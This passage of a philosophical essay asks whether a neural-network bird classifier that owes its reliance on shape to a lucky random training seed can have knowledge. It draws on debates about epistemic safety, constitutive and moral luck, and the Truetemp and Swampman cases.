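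He therefore thinks that belief based on mere statistics may be a better comparison. In a well-known example, the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in a city, and a court must decide whether it is liable for a crash. Blaming Blue Bus would be right more often than not, but its share of the traffic has no direct bearing on whose bus crashed. Likewise, a model that never reports a disease affecting 2% of patients is 98% accurate, though its outputs don't depend on who is ill. The background network similarly relies on where each kind of bird is usually found.

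Vandenburgh tests for this sort of dependence by imagining changes to the input. If a model correctly identifies a gull in front of water, but would also have classified a warbler in front of the same water as a gull, its identification of the gull was unsafe. The mistake about the warbler would be a false belief with the same content as the model's belief about the gull's photo, so the test works without Pritchard's wider form of safety. Vandenburgh counts only similar worlds in which the algorithm gives the same result, so the 70 reruns that classify the gull on the lawn as a land bird would not count.

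His examples change the patient, the animal or the surroundings but keep the same trained model, so they never vary the seed. His argument therefore counts against the background network, and if anything it supports the shape network, whose answer changes when a warbler replaces the gull. The argument extends to seeds only if training is part of the process that forms the belief. In that case the choice of seed is also luck inside the process, and for the gull on the lawn it is worse than the Blue Bus case, because blaming Blue Bus is right 80% of the time and believing a network with an arbitrary seed is right 30% of the time.

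Vandenburgh grants that a model can use an irrelevant feature and still be safe, and the extension has to respect this limit on his argument. He describes a model that receives two numbers, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and has to determine x. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and outputs x = 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, and when x is 0, z is 0. So y affects the calculation but never changes the answer. Two seeds could likewise produce networks that give different weight to the background but classify every bird the same way, and this difference between the seeds wouldn't matter for safety.

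Vandenburgh also finds it plausible that a possibility becomes nearby once its probability exceeds some threshold. For example, a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may give safe answers where SARS is rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, even for a patient who does have Covid. If the same rule applied to seeds, a 70% chance of getting a background network would surely exceed the threshold, and a one-in-a-million chance would not. Defenders of the veritic view would then avoid the worry about rare bad seeds, but they would have to give up Pritchard's account of lotteries.

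### A danger that has passed

The obvious reply to the veritic view is that a finished network no longer depends on its seed. *Knowledge Under Threat* (Bogardus 2012) argues for a general principle that supports this reply. In one of its examples, someone's house is filling with poisonous gas, and she finds her gas mask at the last moment. She was in grave danger a minute ago, but with the mask on she is safe, even though she nearly didn't find it.

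Bogardus applies the point to an example by Juan Comesaña. Andy is giving a party and has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and direct guests down the left-hand road to his house. He doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the usual directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party. One guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. He asks Judy the way and believes what she tells him, which is true. Comesaña took this to be knowledge without safety. Bogardus agrees that the guest knows, but thinks his belief is also safe, because by the time he asks he doesn't look like Michael.

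Bogardus's test is whether the person would believe truly if she formed her belief in that way *in the situation she is then in*. The shape network passes this test when it receives the photo of the gull on the lawn. Its developers risked ending up with a bad network before they trained it, but that risk was over once training finished.

Pritchard would not accept this, as his verdict on a case by Christoph Kelp shows. A demon wants Chris to believe that it is 8.22 when he comes downstairs, and will tamper with the clock if necessary. Chris happens to come down at 8.22, so the demon does nothing, and Chris reads the correct time from a working clock. Bogardus discusses a version with Russell in place of Chris, and says the danger was over once Russell had decided to come down at 8.22. Pritchard thinks Chris might as well be looking at a stopped clock, because the working clock would have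 shown 8.22 whenever he came down.

But Pritchard grants that Chris is right because of his own ability, since the demon never interfered, and he calls this a *cognitive achievement*. Some epistemologists think that knowledge is just cognitive achievement, so they can say that Chris knows. Pritchard thinks their view has a serious drawback, because it allows someone to know even though she could very easily have been wrong. A supporter of the veritic view can treat lucky seeds the same way, giving the shape network credit for really recognising the gull but denying that it knows.

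A similar disagreement arises about luck in general. Borges discusses an example by Jennifer Lackey in which Ramona, a demolition worker, is about to press a button to blow up a warehouse. A mouse has chewed through the wires, but a colleague happens to hang his jacket on a nail there, and the metal hanger closes the circuit. Ramona presses the button and the warehouse blows up. One might say that Ramona was lucky to have control of the explosion but, given that control, not lucky to blow up the warehouse. Lackey replies that the explosion was lucky too, because Ramona got that control by luck.

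If Lackey is right, luck in getting a capacity can carry over to what one does with it, as the veritic view requires. But then everything the woman with the bullet wound later learns is also lucky, and she plainly knows a lot. So a supporter of the view has to explain why her luck is harmless and the seed's luck is not. The best explanation is probably that a slightly different shot would have left her with no beliefs, while a different seed would have left the developers with a false one. This difference is real, but I don't think it settles the matter, because we can change the story so that the bullet nearly damaged her eyesight in a way that would have made her mistake gulls for crows. She still seems to know a gull when she sees one.

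Bogardus doesn't think knowledge requires safety in any case. In his own counterexample, the most accurate clock in the world hangs in Smith's office, and someone has left a radioactive isotope near it. When the isotope decays, which could happen at any moment, the clock will freeze at 8.22. It hasn't decayed yet when Smith looks at the clock at 8.22 and forms a true belief about the time. In many nearby worlds, the clock has already frozen and she looks at it a little earlier or later, so she gets the time wrong. Here the danger has not passed, so her belief is unsafe, but Bogardus thinks she knows what time it is.

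A similar case can be made for seeds. Suppose a program will retrain the classifier with a new seed at some random moment this morning and replace the old network. The photo of the gull on the lawn arrives just before this happens, and the shape network labels it correctly. The danger is not over at that point, but if Smith knows the time, the shape network presumably knows about the gull. Anyone who shares Bogardus's judgment about the clock can therefore accept that a rerun is a nearby case and still reject the veritic view. Those who think Smith was merely lucky will not be persuaded.

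### Lucky answers that could not easily have been wrong

Other critics doubt that the luck relevant to knowledge has much to do with nearby worlds. Hiller and Neta (2007) argue in *Safety and epistemic luck* that the safety condition doesn't properly capture the idea that knowledge excludes luck, and that a similar alternative is also inadequate. In their example, Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. He could not easily have been wrong, but he is right by luck. The background network's answer is similar when the gull is over the sea and only the seed varies. No rerun gets the photo wrong, but the networks that rely on the background would have given the same answer if the bird had been a crow.

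Paulson takes up Lackey's method for constructing such cases. In one of them, Janice drives into a farming town full of barn façades and looks at the only real barn. The town has a strict policy of putting its real barn at the southern end of its land. Janice once lived on that spot and, out of nostalgia, would not have looked anywhere else. So she could hardly have been wrong, but she still seems to be right by luck, since neither the policy nor her nostalgia gives her any better reason to think that she sees a barn.

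The recipe works for seeds. Suppose a company has a strict rule that every training run must use seed 42, and 42 happens to give a shape network. The same seed gives the same network, so the company gets a shape network in all nearby worlds where it obeys its rule, and the network's answer about the gull on the lawn is safe. Another company picks 42 on a whim and gets the same network. It seems absurd that the first network knows about the gull and the second does not, when the only difference is how strictly each company was committed to using that seed.

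A supporter of the veritic view could count worlds with other seeds even when the company would never have used them. This gives the same verdict for both companies, which is an improvement. But the supporter can then no longer say that a bad seed matters because it could easily have been drawn, and needs another explanation of why other seeds are relevant.

Paulson thinks this is a general weakness of modal accounts, because they give the right results only if a prior judgment about the quality of someone's reasons guides the choice of worlds. On his own account, what Janice sees is a good reason to believe that there is a barn only on the assumption that her surroundings are normal. She assumes this, but in that town it is false. Wolfgang Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion in a blog post called *Epistemic luck*. He imagines someone in the nineteenth century who uses Newton's laws to work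 out whether two asteroids will collide. She correctly concludes that they won't, but the laws give the wrong trajectories, and the real reason they miss each other involves general relativity. There may be no nearby world in which they collide, but Schwarz still considers her lucky because she relied on a false assumption and was right anyway.

Suppose a user believes what the classifier tells her about a gull because she assumes that the network relies on the bird rather than the background. If she has the shape network, her assumption is true, and on this account she isn't lucky to be right. If she has the background network, her assumption is false, so even when the network correctly identifies a gull over the sea, she is right by luck. The other seeds don't affect either conclusion. They would matter only if she assumed that training on these photos *generally* produces networks that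 rely on the bird, and that assumption is false whichever network she has.

Borges raises a deeper objection. He argues that something is lucky for a person only if she was not in a position to know beforehand that it would happen. This fits the case of the company with the strict rule fairly well, because nobody there was in a position to know that 42 would give a shape network, however certain they were to use it. But when Borges applies the idea to belief, it implies that someone is lucky to believe something truly only if she is not in a position to know it. We would then have to establish that the network isn't in a position to know about the gull before we could call its answer lucky. Borges concludes that we can't use luck to define knowledge without circularity. If he is right, "true by luck, therefore not knowledge" is a poor argument about seeds as well. A supporter of the veritic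 view could still argue from safety alone that an answer isn't knowledge if the method could easily have given a wrong one, whether or not we call this luck.

### The network or the training procedure

Whether the model's beliefs are true by luck then depends on what counts as the method. If the method is applying the finished network, the other seeds are irrelevant, and the capacity view's verdicts on both networks stand.

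If the method is to train on these photos and believe the output, the shape network's answer about the gull on the lawn is unsafe. But safety then can't distinguish between the two networks' answers about the gull over the sea, even though one network recognises gulls and the other recognises water. Both answers come from the same method. If only the seed varies, both are perfectly safe, and if the photos vary too, both come from a method with an error rate of 3.5%. Pritchard could separate the networks by his further requirement that a knower's success reflect her abilities, but then the finished network's ability makes the difference, even for someone who counts training as part of the method.

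The two choices also have different implications for testing. Suppose the developers test each network on photos of birds out of place, and retrain with a new seed until one passes. With 30 good seeds in 100, this takes a little over three runs on average. If the test catches every background network, the procedure always ends with a shape network, and its answer about the gull on the lawn is safe even if training is part of the method. The network they keep might have the same weights as one that other developers got on their first try and never tested. If the training procedure is the method, only the tested network knows about the gull. If the method is to apply the finished network, both know, and the developers only learn from the test which kind of network they have.

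The right description of the method may differ from one believer to another. The network forms beliefs only by applying its weights, so it is natural to treat the weights as its method. But the developers who never tested their network would have believed whatever network the run produced, and 70 seeds in 100 would have led them to believe that the gull on the lawn was a land bird. The training procedure is at least as good a description of their method as the weights are, and on that description they don't know that the gull is a water bird, even if their network does.

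## The view that the seed is constitutive luck

On what we might call the constitutive view, a good seed brings *constitutive luck*, which is luck in what one is like. The seed helped to determine what the bird classifier would be like, and there was no network that could be lucky or unlucky until the developers ran the training program with some seed. The woman whose brain the bullet missed, by contrast, was alive before anyone fired at her.

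### Four kinds of moral luck

The name comes from Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*. Nagel starts from an idea he finds in Kant, that we shouldn't judge people morally for what they can't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the *Control Principle*. It is hard to deny in the abstract, but our actual judgments seem to violate it all the time. Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck that affect them:

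- *Resultant luck* is luck in how things turn out. A driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for a death. If no child appears, he has only a minor lapse to regret, although he was just as negligent.
- *Circumstantial luck* is luck in the situations one faces. Someone who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power.
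- *Constitutive luck* is luck in one's "inclinations, capacities, and temperament". An envious person hates other people's success even while he congratulates them warmly. We think worse of him for it, though he mostly didn't choose to be envious.
- *Causal luck* is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. If a person's choices follow from causes that were at work before his birth, it is hard to see what he controls. This is the old problem of free will, and some philosophers think that constitutive and circumstantial luck already cover it between them.

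Nagel fears that if we subtracted all this luck from what a person does, nothing would be left to judge.

Baumann adapts the classification to knowledge. The talented mathematician has *ability luck*. A witness who just happens to be at the scene of a crime has *circumstantial luck*. Baumann uses *resultant epistemic luck* for the luck that remains once we take abilities, circumstances and evidence as given, and he thinks only this kind could threaten knowledge. He offers no counterpart to causal luck. Ability luck is evidently the counterpart to constitutive luck, since Nagel's list includes capacities. But constitutive luck also covers traits like envy that have less to do with knowing things.

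The mere possibility of failure doesn't make a success a matter of resultant luck either. In Baumann's example, a skilled archer who hits an easy target might have missed, but he wasn't lucky to hit it.

In Baumann's classification, the shape network's seed gave it ability luck. If its users happen to take clear photos, it has circumstantial luck as well. Given its ability and the clear photo, it isn't lucky to be right about the duck on the lawn. So the classification counts the seed's luck as harmless, just as the capacity view does. The constitutive view adds something only if it matters that the network didn't exist beforehand, or if constitutive luck threatens something that capacity luck does not.

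### No classifier before the seed

Unger allows that a man may have his abilities by accident, but he assumes that the man already exists. A first training run is more like the start of a life. Before the run, there are photos, a program and an architecture, but nothing that could give an answer about a bird. The seed then fixes the starting value of nearly every weight, rather than sparing or damaging one faculty of an otherwise complete network.

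Nagel's notion of luck as a lack of control also helps with the two companies that used seed 42, one by strict rule and one on a whim. Neither the companies nor the networks had any control over what 42 would produce, so the two networks are equally lucky to be what they are.

But luck must involve more than lack of control. Baumann points out that nobody is lucky about the tides merely because nobody controls them. Neil Levy's proposal adds a comparison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* reports that he thinks there is, besides chancy luck, a non-chancy kind that affects a person's traits and that we measure against a reference group, such as other human beings. The natural reference group for a network is the set of reruns. Compared with those, a shape network is lucky because only 30 in 100 are like it, even if its company would never have used another seed.

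This explains why other seeds can be relevant even if nobody could easily have drawn them. However, it doesn't support the veritic view. A tall person is lucky compared with shorter people, but that doesn't mean she could easily have been short. Similarly, comparing the network with the reruns doesn't show that it could easily have been wrong.

### Nobody there to be lucky

Nicholas Rescher thinks that the idea of constitutive luck is confused. He says a person can be fortunate, but not lucky, to have a talent for mathematics, because no earlier version of her received it by chance: "One has to be there to be lucky." *Constitutive Luck* (Latus 2003) names Susan Hurley and Daniel Statman as others who call the notion incoherent, although Latus thinks this sort of luck causes real trouble in ethics and political philosophy.

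The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutive Luck* explains the difficulty by contrast with an ordinary lottery. When we call someone lucky to hold the winning ticket, we compare two outcomes in which she exists. If we call her lucky to have a trait she couldn't have existed without, we seem to imagine a self that exists before it has any properties and then receives some.

Networks at least have a candidate for the bare self. The architecture is the same whatever the seed, and the program sets aside memory for the weights before it fills in any values. But an architecture without weight values can't classify anything. Counting it as the network also seems wrong because all 100 runs would then produce the same network, and so would a run on photos of lorries with the same number of labels.

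In *Against Epistemic Accounts of Luck*, Hill defends constitutive luck while attacking general theories of luck that make it depend on what a person knows or has evidence for. Borges's theory is one of them, since it counts an event as lucky for someone only if she wasn't in a position to know that it would happen. Hill's example is a child with a genetic disease. Before the child exists, she has no evidence about anything, and once she exists, the disease is already a fact, so these theories can't count her as unlucky.

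A defender could reword the condition to require only that it is *not the case* that she was in a position to know, which is true of someone who doesn't exist yet. Hill finds the change ad hoc. It also makes all constitutive luck equally chancy, whereas we usually think a person is luckier if her gift is rare. Similarly, it would treat a shape network that one seed in 100 produces exactly like one that 99 in 100 produce.

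Hill then makes three replies to Rescher's suggestion that such cases involve fortune and not luck. First, chance may well be involved, since not every trait is essential to its owner and some could easily have been different. Second, many people would call a child with a debilitating disease terribly unlucky, whatever she was in a position to know. Third, the theories Hill attacks oddly imply that the disease could be bad luck for the child's parents but not for the child.

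Hill's third reply is much weaker when applied to classifiers. It seems natural to say that a bad seed is bad luck for the developers and not for the network. We resist the corresponding claim about the child because she is the one who suffers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we generally attribute luck to beings with interests. A dog can be lucky to survive a rockfall, but a car can be lucky only in the sense that its survival matters to us.

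Rescher measures a person's luck in an event by multiplying the event's significance for them by one minus its probability. If 30 seeds in 100 are good, the developers' luck is 0.7 times the significance of a sound classifier for them. If the network has no interests, the event has zero significance for it, so its luck is also zero.

But luck doesn't always have to be luck for someone. We can say that Pluto's discovery was a matter of luck without mentioning anyone for whom it was good or bad. Baumann treats the luck that matters to knowledge this way, counting a true belief as lucky when it is accidental and leaving aside whether having it is good for anyone. A network without interests could therefore still be right by accident. Rescher's objection and the question of interests bear on whether the network is lucky, but they don't show that its answers are free of epistemic luck.

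### Would another seed have produced another network?

The developers got a network that relies on shape. Could that same network have relied on the background instead, or would another seed have given them a different network? Different ways of deciding what counts as the same network give different answers.

If one identifies a network with its exact weights, a different seed would nearly always produce a different network. So would one more batch of training, since every batch shifts the weights a little. By a similar standard, a person would become someone else whenever she learned something.

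A second way is to go by origin. Saul Kripke argued that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg, and that a wooden table could not have been made from a different block of wood, although someone could have made a similar table from the other block. If starting weights are to a network what the block is to the table, a run with different starting weights would have produced a different network. The order of the photos is more like upbringing. Two runs can begin from the same starting weights and receive the photos in different orders, and on this view the same network might have turned out either way. An ordinary seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the photos, so a rerun with a different seed usually changes both.

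Finally, people often use "the classifier" to mean whatever network the company has deployed under that name. The classifier could then easily have relied on the background, but only in the sense that the Prime Minister could easily have been taller if a taller candidate had won the election. This doesn't mean that the actual winner could have been taller.

The origin view seems the most reasonable of the three for a first training run, though no fact about networks forces anyone to adopt it. If it is right, the actual shape network could not have begun as one of the reruns with other starting weights. In one of Derek Parfit's examples about future people, a fourteen-year-old girl has a child now instead of waiting, and gives the child a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so the actual child can't say that waiting would have been better for it. Likewise,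 a background network can't be unlucky that the developers didn't use a better seed, since that seed would have produced a different network. The luck, good or bad, belongs to the developers, and the users share in it.

This doesn't free the network from constitutive luck altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt that origins set any limit to a person's good or bad luck, even if people have their origins essentially. Their genes can change before or after conception, and their surroundings determine which traits count as talents. Similarly, a network with the same starting weights could have been given the lawn photos early in training and learned to ignore the lawn. Where the network is used can also determine whether the same finished weights are a talent or a handicap.

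If a rerun would have produced the same network, the network itself is lucky to rely on shape, assuming a network can be lucky.

### The seed of a second training run

Many classifiers go through two stages of training, each with its own seed. In *pretraining*, a network starts from random weights and learns from a large, general collection of data. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the network further on a smaller collection for a particular task, such as the photos of water birds and land birds. The fine-tuning seed typically determines the order of the new photos and the starting values of a small new part that turns the network's existing features into the new labels.

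When the developers pick the fine-tuning seed, the network already exists and can tell many shapes and backgrounds apart, so Rescher's objection no longer obviously applies. We can naturally say that a network learned to classify by shape and that the same network could have learned to classify by background. If the developers copy the pretrained network and fine-tune 100 copies, each with a different seed, none of the resulting networks could have been one of the others, but each could have had another's seed.

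A fine-tuning seed is therefore closer to the bullet than a pretraining seed is, because the network, like the woman, already existed. But the bullet only left intact abilities she already had, while fine-tuning gives the network a new one.

Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* offers a better comparison. A glitch in the registrar's computer puts a student, Emma, in the class of an excellent historian, who teaches her an obscure fact about Napoleon. Without the glitch, she would have had a less knowledgeable professor. Carter counts this as luck about the agent and not about the belief.

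In Carter's story, the other professor would not have passed on the fact. The story is closer to the case of the seeds if we suppose that he would have mistakenly taught Emma a falsehood. She still seems to know what the good historian taught her, though without the glitch she would now have a false belief about the same question. Anyone who agrees should be inclined to say that a fine-tuned shape network knows about the duck on the lawn.

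A supporter of the veritic view could reply that Emma's method is to believe whichever professor the computer assigns her. But that would imply that many students with excellent teachers know much less history than we thought.

### Credit for an ability that nobody earned

In ethics, constitutive luck raises doubts about whether people deserve credit or blame. If a brave woman owes her courage to her genes and upbringing, it is not obvious why she should get credit for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a corollary of the Control Principle, that we shouldn't judge two people differently if the only differences between them come from factors beyond their control.

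No corollary like this holds for knowledge. The shape network and the background network differ only because of a seed that neither controlled. If such a corollary held, either both networks would know that the duck on the lawn is a water bird or neither would. The background network classifies the duck as a land bird, so it doesn't know. But its error can't be enough to show that the shape network doesn't know either.

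Michael Zimmerman's treatment of moral luck shows the same contrast. George kills Henry. Georg doesn't kill Henrik, but only because he is too timid, or because he is deaf and never hears Henrik's insults. Zimmerman holds that Georg is just as blameworthy as George if he would have killed Henrik but for such a feature. One may or may not accept this about blame, but it would be absurd to say the same about knowledge. The background network would have known what the duck is with another seed, but that doesn't mean it knows with the seed it had.

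Zimmerman makes an exception for traits that a person couldn't have lacked, because then it isn't true that they would have acted differently without them. On Zimmerman's view, blame depends on what the same person would have done, so identity matters to blame. But whether the background network knows about the duck depends on what it actually believes and why.

Nagel sees a threat to knowledge because our beliefs, too, come from causes that we don't ultimately control, so true beliefs can seem to be only "pure biological luck". In a note he describes a possible answer, that knowledge consists of true beliefs formed in certain ways, and the knower doesn't have to control every part of the process. He objects that this kind of answer doesn't explain why the sceptical worry seemed so natural. He may be right, but his worry applies equally to everyone's knowledge, so it gives no special reason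 to doubt that a network with a lucky seed has knowledge.

Credit does enter the theory of knowledge, through the requirement that a knower's success reflect her ability. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that this requirement is independent of the ban on luck. In his example, a man called Temp checks the room's temperature on a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. A hidden helper controls the heating and, whenever Temp looks, makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, so they are safe, but he doesn't know the temperature, because his beliefs don't respond to it as they should. Instead, the helper changes the temperature to match his beliefs, as the demon changes the socks to match a coin-tosser's guess.

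Pritchard holds that a cognitive ability must at least be reliable and fit in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. The second requirement matters in the case of Alvin, who has a brain lesion. Its only odd effect is to make him believe that he has a brain lesion. He can't be wrong about this, but he is right despite his abilities, not because of them.

Some philosophers require more for knowledge. On what Pritchard calls *strong virtue epistemology*, a person knows something if and only if her ability is the main explanation of her being right, so that her success is primarily to her credit. An opponent of lucky seeds could then argue that the shape network is right about the duck on the lawn because of its seed, since 70 of the 100 runs would have been wrong, and that the seed is not one of the network's abilities.

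The seed is part of the explanation, but it helps only by giving the network its ability. A good explanation of someone's success can mention where her ability came from and still credit the ability. Temp's helper, by contrast, makes him right without giving him any ability. Temp would start making mistakes at once if we removed the helper, whereas the shape network would go on recognising ducks even if the developers deleted every record of the seed.

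"Credit" here does not have to mean praise. Hardly anyone has earned her eyesight, and if knowledge required earned abilities, hardly anyone would know that it is raining by looking out of the window. Some moral philosophers similarly distinguish judging that a person is vicious from holding him accountable for it. We can likewise call the shape network good at recognising birds without thinking that it deserves anything.

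The background network gets less credit when it labels a gull over the sea correctly. It succeeds partly because it can recognise water and partly because gulls spend much of their time near water, which the network has no part in. Its success depends on favourable surroundings in a way that the shape network's doesn't, though it isn't quite in Temp's position, since no one is moving gulls to suit its answers.

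The requirement that abilities fit together matters more for fine-tuned networks. After a single training run, everything a network can do comes from the same process, so there may be no older abilities for the new one to clash with. A pretrained network may already respond to the shapes of birds, and a bad fine-tuning seed may then attach the label "water bird" to ripples. That network has part of the ability needed to recognise a duck on a lawn but still gives the wrong answer. A good seed connects the label to an ability the network already had, so the fine-tuned shape network has, if anything, a better claim to credit than one trained in a single run.

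Carter suggests a stricter test in a footnote about True Temp, a man in whom a device produces correct beliefs about the temperature. Carter thinks we can't credit these beliefs to the man's abilities, because he can't set out to learn the temperature and the truth just comes to him. A classifier can't set out to do anything either, so on this test no classifier has knowledge, whether its seed was lucky or unlucky. The test may be too strict, since a loud noise also just comes to us and we know that we heard it.

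Pritchard also doubts that moral luck is a problem in its own right. He thinks Nagel and Bernard Williams, who introduced the term, never identify a specifically moral difficulty, and that their examples trouble us because they involve reflective luck, the kind the naive chicken-sexer has. If he is right, calling the seed constitutive luck adds no new threat.

Even a critic of Pritchard could accept this point about seeds, because a classifier can't be blamed or praised. Without blame or praise, little of Nagel's problem remains except general scepticism about knowledge.

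### Whose luck and whose knowledge

The question of identity might seem to settle whether the network knows, because the usual safety condition concerns only errors that the *same believer* could easily have made. If another seed would have produced a different network, the shape network could not have made the reruns' mistakes, because it would not have existed. It would have had no beliefs, much as the woman would have had none if the bullet had gone through her brain. The network's answer about the duck on the lawn would then be safe even if training counts as part of the method.

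This argument proves too much. Suppose a machine builds tiny programs, each of which contains one randomly chosen number and gives it as the number of moons Mars has. Suppose also that a program built around a different number would have been a different program. One of the programs contains the number 2, which is correct, and it could never have given any other answer. If we treat its output as a belief, the belief is perfectly safe, but the program obviously doesn't know how many moons Mars has, because it lacks the ability to find out. The shape network differs from the program because it has an ability to recognise birds, whether or not another seed would have produced another network.

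Identity doesn't seem to matter in the other direction either. Suppose that a girl can tell red from green because of a gene that might easily have mutated after her conception, leaving her colour-blind. Her neighbour has the same gene, but nobody who lacked it could have been the neighbour. Both look at a ripe tomato in good light and know that it is red. The girl may be luckier than her neighbour, but she doesn't know any less about the tomato.

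So the constitutive view agrees with the capacity view about whether the network has knowledge, but differs about whose luck it is. In a first training run, the luck belongs mainly to the network's makers and users. After fine-tuning, it more plausibly belongs to the network itself, if the network has interests that luck can serve.

In Baumann's terms, the developers and users have circumstantial luck, because they happen to have a good instrument in front of them. They would have been the same people whatever the seed, but most seeds would have given them a worse network to trust. Whether they know what the duck is therefore depends on whether someone can learn from a reliable instrument she got by accident.

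## Whether a reliable faculty or instrument acquired by accident gives knowledge

A user of the shape network has a good instrument by accident, and the network itself has a good faculty by accident. Philosophers have thought experiments about both situations. In some, a freak event gives a person a reliable new way of forming beliefs. In others, a person reads a thermometer or a watch that could easily have misled him. The usual verdict is that these people have true beliefs but not knowledge. This is a problem for the capacity view, which holds that luck in acquiring an ability doesn't prevent it from giving knowledge.

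### Norman, Truetemp and a brain lesion

The stories about faculties are mostly objections to *reliabilism*. In Alvin Goldman's version of this theory, whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the processes that cause it are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. The believer doesn't have to know anything about those processes.

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the story of Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain matters. Norman has no evidence that anyone has such a power, or that he has it himself. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, but he has no evidence for this belief. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to believe it and therefore doesn't know where the President is.

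In Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case, as *Mr. True-Temp* (2006) describes it, an experimental surgeon implants a "tempucomp" in Mr Truetemp's head. The device combines a very accurate thermometer with a computer that can produce thoughts. Its tip, no larger than a pinhead, sits unnoticed on his scalp. The tip records the temperature, and the device makes him think of it. His thoughts about the temperature are correct, but he has no idea why he has them. Lehrer denies that he knows the temperature. Lehrer is arguing against *externalism*, the wider family of theories to which reliabilism belongs. *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* defines externalism as the view that a suitable relationship to the world can turn true belief into knowledge "without our having any idea of that relationship".

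In *Reliabilism*, a chapter of his book *Warrant: The Current Debate*, Alvin Plantinga describes a man whose brain lesion gives him a variety of beliefs, most of them wildly false. One true belief among them is that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence for it and attributes his odd opinions to an original turn of mind. Plantinga says we can also suppose that three famous experts have examined him and mistakenly declared his brain normal. The process that produces this one belief is perfectly reliable, but Plantinga thinks the man is right only by a lucky accident.

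BonJour and Lehrer think the believer lacks a reason, from his own point of view, to trust what comes into his head. If knowledge requires such a reason, a bird classifier lacks knowledge regardless of its seed, as the case of the naive chicken-sexer already suggested. Others think Truetemp has a defeater, a positive reason to distrust his beliefs about the temperature. Plantinga, in a reply reproduced in *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* (2010), points out that Truetemp presumably thinks he is built like other people, none of whom can sense the exact temperature, and that everyone he meets scoffs at his claim that he can. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) also appeals to a defeater, and explains it by properly working mechanisms that monitor a person's own beliefs.

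Neither explanation applies to a classifier whose only beliefs are about birds, since it has no view of how classifiers normally work and no mechanism for monitoring its beliefs. Both would apply to a woman if a surgeon secretly put the shape network into her head and she found herself thinking "water bird" about photos she had never seen. She ought to wonder where the thought came from. The network gives her the same answers it gives its developers, but she has other beliefs that count against those answers.

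### Reliable by coincidence, or because of training

Plantinga himself explains the lesion case by saying that the man's faculties are not working properly. He uses *warrant* for whatever turns true belief into knowledge. Plantinga (1993) holds in *Why We Need Proper Function* that a belief has warrant if and only if it comes from faculties that are functioning properly, in an appropriate environment, according to a design plan successfully aimed at truth. The design plan can come from God or from evolution.

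Another case from *Reliabilism* isolates the relevant kind of accident. After a mix-up in a clinic, a patient comes to believe, whenever his right shoulder hurts, that something is wrong with his left knee. He then gets a brain tumour that occasionally constricts a vein in his left knee and, at the same time, causes a sharp pain in his right shoulder. The pain is now a reliable sign of trouble in the knee, but the tumour doesn't explain why he takes it as a sign. He is reliable only because two unrelated misfortunes happen to match.

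Training produces reliability differently, by correcting errors, so a network ends up using a feature partly because that feature gets the labels right. The seed determines which of two successful features the network uses, but it is no coincidence that the network uses a successful one. A better analogue of the patient would be an untrained network whose random weights happen, by a minuscule chance, to sort birds by shape.

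Training rewarded shape and background equally, so chance does contribute more to the shape network's success on the lawn than to its success on the pond. But the network uses the same ability on both. Similarly, our ancestors' eyes didn't evolve for reading print, yet we don't conclude that readers are right about the words on a page by accident.

Whether the networks function properly depends on which design plan we use. All 100 networks carry out a plan to match the training labels, but only 30 carry out the developers' plan, which was to recognise water birds anywhere. *Plantinga-warrant and reliabilist warrant* (2014) argues that a design plan isn't always necessary, and that it sometimes seems enough if someone intends the faculty to have the reliable results it has. The shape network also meets this condition, because its developers intended it to classify birds correctly.

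One of Plantinga's cases also casts doubt on the earlier suggestion that the background network might know what a duck is in a place where ducks never leave the water. A man has a rare malady that makes him believe, whenever he hears a certain tune, that a large purple animal is nearby. He travels to a part of Australia where, unknown to him, the tune is the love call of a large purple bird. His belief is nearly always true there, but Plantinga says it has no warrant, at least at first. Moving the background network to a lake where its rule holds looks a little like this. However, the network learned its rule from photos in which the rule held, whereas the man's malady had nothing to do with purple animals.

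### Swampman

The hardest case for Plantinga is Swampman, which Ernest Sosa borrows from Donald Davidson. In it, Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree and vaporises his body. By chance, the tree turns into a molecule-by-molecule replica of him, which returns to his house and carries on with the article he was writing. Davidson doubted that such a replica would have any thoughts. Sosa thinks it would have beliefs and know things. If Sosa is right, knowledge can't require a design plan, because nothing designed Swampman.

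Plantinga first replies that he doubts a creature capable of belief could pop into existence by chance, and that failing to see why something is impossible is not the same as seeing that it is possible. But if it could happen, he thinks such a creature might equally well pop into existence with a design plan. If Swampman got drunk or had a heart attack, we would say that something in him was working badly. Sosa objects that he no longer grasps what "design plan" means if a thing can have one without being designed, consciously or unconsciously. His objection seems fair, because if Plantinga's second reply is right, we can no longer infer anything about a faculty's history from its having a design plan.

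Swampman resembles the untrained network with lucky weights, so anyone who thinks that Swampman knows things should be willing to say the same of that network, if it has beliefs at all. Granting that the shape network knows things is a much smaller concession, because that network has a history of correction that Swampman lacks. Even a philosopher who insists on proper function can therefore accept that the shape network knows things while denying that Swampman does.

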